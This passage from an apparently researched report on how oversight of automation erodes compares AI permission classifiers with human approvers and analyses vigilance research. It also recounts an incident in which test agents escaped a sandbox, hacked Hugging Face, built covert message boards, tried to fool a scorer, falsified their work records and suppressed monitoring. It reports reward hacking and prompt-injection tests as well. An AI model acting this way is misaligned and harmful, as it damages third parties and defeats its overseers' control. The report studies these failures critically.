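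At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked for its user's approval before almost every action that could change something. By late November, a second AI model made most of those approval decisions by default.

### From prompts to a classifier

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, records that Claude Code could originally read the files in its project freely but needed the user's explicit approval to edit a file or run a command. This put the user in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan's scale.

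Users soon made exceptions by writing rules that always allow certain commands, such as a test they were tired of approving. Some rules are much broader, such as one that allows any command beginning with "python", since a Python program can do almost anything its user can. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

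OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every "python" command. One configuration file permanently approved a command that starts another agent with its restrictions off.

Many people stopped approving commands altogether. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported that new users ran Claude Code with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

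Anthropic then introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) takes over the approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how far it had spread by late November.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use auto mode, and how |
|---|---|
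| 24 March | Customers on the Team plan, as an optional preview |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users, as an option |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces it as the default in most Claude apps from the following week, on the same three plans |
| Late November | Default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, on every plan |

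Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval, and anyone can switch back to it. But the software also encourages people to leave manual approval, since a prompt to approve a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode for the rest of the session.

### What other companies do

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. It can work freely inside the sandbox but needs approval to go beyond it. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives that approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

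- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7.
- Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3. But in May, approval prompts still went to users unless they chose Auto-review, according to OpenAI's documentation.

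Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, went further in June by making a classifier that reviews the agent's actions the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include an interruption. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, businesses that build agents on Amazon's Bedrock service can instead have an agent hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action before it runs.

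### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and then takes a slower look at anything it would block.

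The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user.

If a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program) and Claude tries to delete branches from the team's shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

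In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as permission. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

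### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how carefully people check commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

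The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
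| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, similarly described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The Citigroup trader who overrode 711 warnings had also seen that warning box often.

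Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because most prompts are harmless. It is more revealing that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a larger piece of work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. But it does show that the same users are willing to say no when the decision is about the direction of the work instead of a single command.

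### How far to trust the comparison

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in these results, also says that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes.

The experiment's 13.6% is good evidence that routine prompts are a poor check, but not a reliable estimate of what programmers would catch on their own company's systems. The testers had no databases or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Those who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared may have been people who click quickly, so fatigue might not explain the whole fall from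 17% to 5%. A "clearly dangerous" command is also probably the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had taken a seriously harmful action without an explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions contain riskier work. Users' own broad approval rules also apply in manual mode but not in auto mode, so some of the harmful "manual" actions may have run without anyone reviewing them.

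Anthropic also had outside firms test auto mode against deliberate attacks. In one test, testers tried 720 times to hijack the agent by hiding instructions in material it read, and every attempt failed. In another, the classifier missed 7% of simulated attacks, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison found the argument about tired reviewers convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about hijacking and noted that the classifier had still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

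### Limits the user never stated

An independent test that November produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, including Qwen Code from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 128 tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files. For each task, the benchmark defined which objects the agent was allowed to change.

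| Agent | Forbidden actions its checker approved | Permitted actions its checker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers did so badly mainly because users' requests left out the rules. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments, and it tried to delete a colleague's files as well. The benchmark's rules allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using more capable models as checkers did not reliably help.

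Adding one sentence that stated the limits cut the share of forbidden actions that the checkers missed from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. The samples are small, and three runs on the same 24 Claude Code actions gave 10, 13 and 16 misses.

These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, which tested commands that anyone should refuse. Yang and colleagues tested commands that were wrong because of something the user had not mentioned. The user often knows which files belong to a colleague, but the classifier has that information only if somebody provides it. For such actions, a person who reads the prompt could do better than the classifier, but neither study measured how often people do.

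### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's February study supports a more favourable view of what experienced users do. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic thinks newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. The company therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action.

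The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users are paying attention, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had what they needed, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have done that. A user can see within a few minutes that an agent has misunderstood the task and redirect it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts.

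Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One of his agents worked from ten at night until five in the morning. He still switches back to manual approval before Claude sends code review comments to a colleague.

The February figures also come from people who had chosen automatic approval, often after hundreds of sessions. Since August, many new users have started with it, before they could learn when to step in.

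Claude can also stop on its own to ask a question. In February, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and called such stops an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on such questions. Auto mode has thus removed most approvals and also weakened one of the checks that might have replaced them.

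### More agents, more misses

If Anthropic's catch rates are roughly right, automatic approval makes each action safer. Total harm also depends on how many actions agents take once nobody has to approve each one.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day that need approval, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. OpenAI's reviewer refused a similar share in the company's illustration, 7 of 10,000 actions, but a refused action is not necessarily dangerous.

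| Agents and reviewer | Dangerous actions a day | Share missed | Dangerous actions that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, a person | 0.2 | 86.4% | 0.17 |
| 1 agent, the classifier | 0.2 | 11% | 0.02 |
| 8 agents, the classifier | 1.6 | 11% | 0.18 |
| 100 agents, the classifier | 20 | 11% | 2.2 |

When a person approves each action, about one dangerous action gets through every six days. The classifier checks each action better, so a single agent gets one through every six or seven weeks, but a hundred agents together get more than two through every day.

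The total passes its old level at about eight agents. This threshold depends on the catch rates but not on the assumed danger rate, which affects the old and new totals equally. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's early test on real cases, the threshold falls to about five agents. If it misses 54%, as it did with limits that users had not stated, two agents are enough to pass the old level, assuming people still catch only 13.6%.

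A company could hardly run a hundred agents with manual approval. The agents would produce 20,000 prompts a day, and at ten seconds each, reviewing them would take seven people working full eight-hour days. If those reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, about 17 would still get through each day, far more than with the classifier. Manual approval therefore protected the company mostly by making it impractical to run so many agents. Automatic approval removes this incidental limit, even where the classifier is the better reviewer.

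### Reviewing the finished code

Anthropic lets Claude edit project files without a check partly because programmers can review those edits later. Most companies do this through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before they are added to the shared code, but this review is also under strain.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. They roughly doubled it in ten months. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

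| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

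Neither the share of changes that the company later reversed nor the share of follow-up repairs rose. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures would miss undiscovered flaws and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company had also given its developers unlimited AI tools and a public target, so its experience may not be typical.

The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research that found many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing on the rest. But it cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

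*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used for AI research and development. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally. The clearest drop was among people who run fleets of agents. Other people reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and less than 30% by 2026.

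## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise inside a sandbox and did not intend the agents to communicate with one another or reach the internet. They got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software.

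A programmer who uses a coding agent can watch it and interrupt it, but OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents, and nobody approved their actions. Oversight depended on the sandbox, monitoring tools and staff who could stop a test. Staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the break-in.

### The signals before the break-in

Most of what outsiders know about these signals comes from OpenAI's own technical report. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the software server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. Separate logins and storage areas might have stopped them from exchanging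 notes.

By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not report whom the team told. It lacked a rule for who must be told of such behaviour and who then decides whether training continues. Training continued, and the model that carried out most of the July attack was in training during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet.

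On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator control of the server, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. OpenAI's responders investigated, unlike Knight Capital's staff, who had left their warning emails unread. They traced the scan to a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. They also found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

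OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have expected odd traffic from a test in which models are supposed to hack, much as Citigroup's traders expected their warning box. They also seem to have missed that agents already controlled the server, but they knew that agents were attacking something outside the exercise. The power to stop the test should have worked as a check, but the people advising on it judged that nobody needed to use it.

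Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. Responders returned on 5 July after an alert, and this time they found accounts and programs that agents had set up. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' logins and built a clean replacement. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the server software.

This dealt with the flaw quickly but not with the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that it existed or why the messages mattered. OpenAI approved a restart, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Before approving it, OpenAI should have examined why agents had attacked the server as well as how. The clean server no longer held the old messages, but the model had already learned to look for such channels.

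### The break-in and its discovery

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins that somebody had exposed in a public dataset. Early the next morning, agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's own systems, and 26 minutes later those credentials were on the message board. By 13 July agents had copied four of the company's private code repositories.

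OpenAI reports no alert of its own from those days. It was monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly when staff used models for coding, not in research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The attack lost much of its force by accident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluator METR carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, reports that many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that it ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, so the victim's own safeguards ended the intrusion.

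Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had affected its data. Some OpenAI staff had known for almost three weeks that agents were using the software server to get further into the network. When the two companies later compared their findings, they saw that the server's name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether the attacker could be one of its own systems, it might have made the connection that day.

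On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on the research network. Agents then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and nearly five hours after the alert they were still taking over parts of the test's infrastructure. During the night responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

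### Which alarms worked

| Date | Was there an alarm? | Did staff see what the agents were doing? | Did anyone stop the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed by itself | Partly | Not as far as OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | Yes | Largely | No |
| 5 July | Yes, after the server crashed | Responders found the compromise, but leaders didn't know about the messages | For two days |
| 8–13 July | None that OpenAI reports | No | Hugging Face did |
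| 19 July | Yes | By the next day | Yes |

A natural reading is that the alarms worked, but nobody who would have acted on them learned what they meant. That fits the events of 5 July, when leaders approved a restart without knowing what responders had found in June. It may also fit those of 26 May, but OpenAI has published too little about that day to be sure.

Passing alerts on to the right people would have solved only part of the problem. The people who handled the 27 June alert understood much of what it meant and could recommend a stop, but they had no standard for how bad an agent's behaviour had to be before a test ended. During the break-in itself, OpenAI's alarms apparently produced no alerts to pass on for several days. Stopping the test on 27 June would have done more, since the first breach of Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early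 signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly one every six seconds. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators attribute about 95% of those 700 to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, which was running without its usual safeguards.

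Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

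OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR concludes that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so most were interested in both. The difference still matters for oversight, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that want to manipulate whoever checks their work. At least 96 of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The false entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

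The investigators also searched about 1,300 agents' records for any that had considered telling a person what was going on. They found between three and six, but none told a person. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Others decided that reporting was not their task, or raised their concern on the message board.

Agents sometimes restrained one another. One asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner through a hacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But another agent announced a plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. That is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, acting unless someone objects in time, though hardly anyone could object within 40 seconds. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

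These agents therefore did not provide the incidental check that human accomplices do, which is the risk that one of them might tell someone. OpenAI could give agents an obvious way to report a problem, which would at least remove the excuse that there was no one to tell. But agents might not use it, since even those that thought of reporting did not look for a way to do so.

The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions with them and could redact any non-public information, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model or fetch data themselves. They had only one agent's record from before 6 July. The remaining records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI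 agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found them error-prone and could not rule out that they had misled it.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It also acknowledges that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in. More importantly, the agreement excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation worked. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did, but no comparable published review has covered OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May, June and July.

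### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Training had also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page didn't allow this. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. The description "rare" is therefore only partly convincing. The scale of the attack was unusual, but since May staff had seen agents go beyond their limits and use improvised message boards.

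OpenAI also stresses that the products its customers use have safeguards that this test lacked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it ran Auto-review, its AI reviewer for coding agents, on some of the agents' records. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In a separate experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in OpenAI's products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task.

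These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them itself, after it knew what to look for. The same reviewer did badly in the test by Yang and colleagues, where users had not stated their limits, though breaking out of a sandbox should be easier to recognise. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and one was enough to find the first logins. But agents joined partly because others had, so a much smaller group might never have got that far.

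OpenAI had a reason to remove the safeguards that block hacking, because a test of how well a model can hack is useless if the model refuses. That reason does not explain why nothing checked whether an agent was attacking its assigned target or somebody else's computer.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut the research sandboxes off from the software server, then started to rebuild their defences in several independent layers, so that one flaw could no longer let an agent out. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

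The most important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In June, the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and on rules for who decides to pause a test and who approves a restart.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for these agents, which spread Hugging Face's credentials in 26 minutes. The new rule will work best if monitoring catches early steps, such as the first notes on a message board, days before an agent reaches another company.

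*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August the company also paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security. That month it asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which the state's AI safety law does not require. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might still be necessary.

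### The legal aftermath

On 3 August the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Relying on press reports, they alleged that OpenAI had ignored several warnings, including notes in which an agent explained how to get around the company's restrictions. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. In September a lawsuit asked a court to prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026).

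California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of those incidents. The state wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up any profits from that conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

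No court has ruled on these allegations, and one conflicts with OpenAI's published account. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own admission, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own tool raised an alert on 19 July, before the two companies connected their investigations. If the case forces OpenAI to hand over internal documents, they could show who received the May and June warnings, which METR had no mandate to ask about.

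Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This matters for the new monitoring because a rule that staff must pause a test after an alert doesn't help if an agent can prevent the alert.

OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously and has published detailed reports about it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His point has some support, since METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. METR also cites a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber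 tests.

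## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, people kept some checks and lost others. They removed some outright and weakened others so much that they still exist on paper but stop very little. They also restored a few, usually by having a machine do what a person used to do.

| Case | Choosing the goal or target | Approving the action | Limits from human labour | Power to interrupt | Review afterwards | A person who answers for it |
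|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange floor to May 2010 | Kept | Removed | Removed | Restored | Kept | Emptied |
| Knight Capital and Citigroup | Kept | Emptied | Removed, then restored | Restored | Kept | Emptied |
| Target lists for air strikes | Emptied | Emptied | Removed | Kept | Restored, then emptied | Emptied |
| Drones that finish an attack | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed | Unclear | Kept |
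| Worms | Emptied | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Break-ins run by AI agents | Kept | Removed | Removed, then partly restored | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Coding agents | Kept | Emptied, then restored | Removed | Kept | Emptied | Kept |
| OpenAI's test agents | Emptied | Removed | Removed | Emptied, then restored | Kept | Emptied |

Some entries are debatable. Much of the row for target lists depends on the officers' account, which Israel's military disputes. Approval of coding agents' commands counts as restored because a classifier now blocks most of the clearly dangerous ones, although no person looks at the commands. For worms and break-ins, "kept" in the last column means only that attackers are about as hard to punish as before.

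### The usual order

The limits that came from human labour disappeared in all eight cases, usually first. The same number of people then had far more decisions to approve, which helped to make approval a formality. It was then easy to argue for dropping approval or giving it to a machine. People tended to keep the power to interrupt for longer, and the choice of goal longest.

Four cases fit this order well: the exchange floor, the two brokers, the break-ins run by agents, and coding agents. The other four depart from it. Pilots of drones with terminal guidance lost the power to interrupt while they still chose and approved every target, because jamming happened to cut the link at the end of the flight. A worm's author gives up most checks at once by releasing it. Nobody ever approved each action of OpenAI's test agents, so there was no approval to weaken. With target lists, software began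 proposing whom to attack around the time reviews became short, so people's control over the choice of target weakened early. The order is therefore a tendency, and using it to predict the next loss would often give the wrong answer.

There is a clearer pattern in when checks were restored. Exchanges, brokers and OpenAI put them back after expensive, public failures. Anthropic is an exception, since it did not wait for a disaster and introduced its classifier because people were approving nearly everything.

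### Attention fades

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines and missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments have found the same decline.

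Mackworth also tested remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Telling reviewers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals from everything else or start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Suppose a reviewer scores every request for suspicion and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless and dangerous requests each follow a bell curve, with averages two standard deviations apart and the threshold halfway between them.

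| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the day | 84% | 16% |
| Later, if the threshold has risen by one standard deviation | 50% | 2% |
| Later, if the averages are only one standard deviation apart | 50% | 16% |

Either change lowers the catch rate to 50%, so the two can be told apart only by how often people refuse harmless requests. According to the review, people may also stop looking for a while. They then miss all requests, dangerous or harmless, which looks in the data like a mixture of the other two changes.

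In many experiments the main change was in the threshold, perhaps because people learned how rare the signals were. The National Academies also cite studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. This supports planting wrong requests among real ones. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if it is deliberately made to fail too often.

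These experiments mostly used faint signals, such as a slightly brighter flash, whereas a command that deletes a database is written in plain text. But Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so a similar decline seems to happen with text.

### Trust in the machine

Attention fades on any dull watch, with or without a computer, but automation bias requires a machine that people have come to trust. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that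 the machine has not flagged and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

This fits the Citigroup case, where the desk that ignored 284 alerts was answering clients' calls at the time. It is also a reason for caution about having programmers supervise several agents at once and about relying on a second reviewer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design also contributes to the bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots.

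### Skills that nobody uses

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work of people who supervise automatic equipment in factories and power plants. It explains that an experienced operator changes a setting with a few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

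Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. When people ran such plants by hand, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time to do this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

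Lisanne Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This broke the rules but kept the operators in practice.

Even a skilled supervisor has no good way to tell which of a computer's decisions to reject if the firm installed it because it makes better decisions than people do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A programmer has the same difficulty judging a classifier that catches far more dangerous commands than programmers do.

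*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* finds that technology became faster and more reliable in the three decades after Bainbridge wrote, but that the ironies she described remained. Skill loss is the feature of the eight cases with the least evidence. Coding agents are too recent for anyone to know how well programmers who started out using them will review code in ten years.

### Odd events become normal

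The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers at NASA came to accept a fault that later destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. She called the process the normalisation of deviance.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas eroding them. When erosion first occurred, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate it. They then treated further erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' idea of normal experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation.

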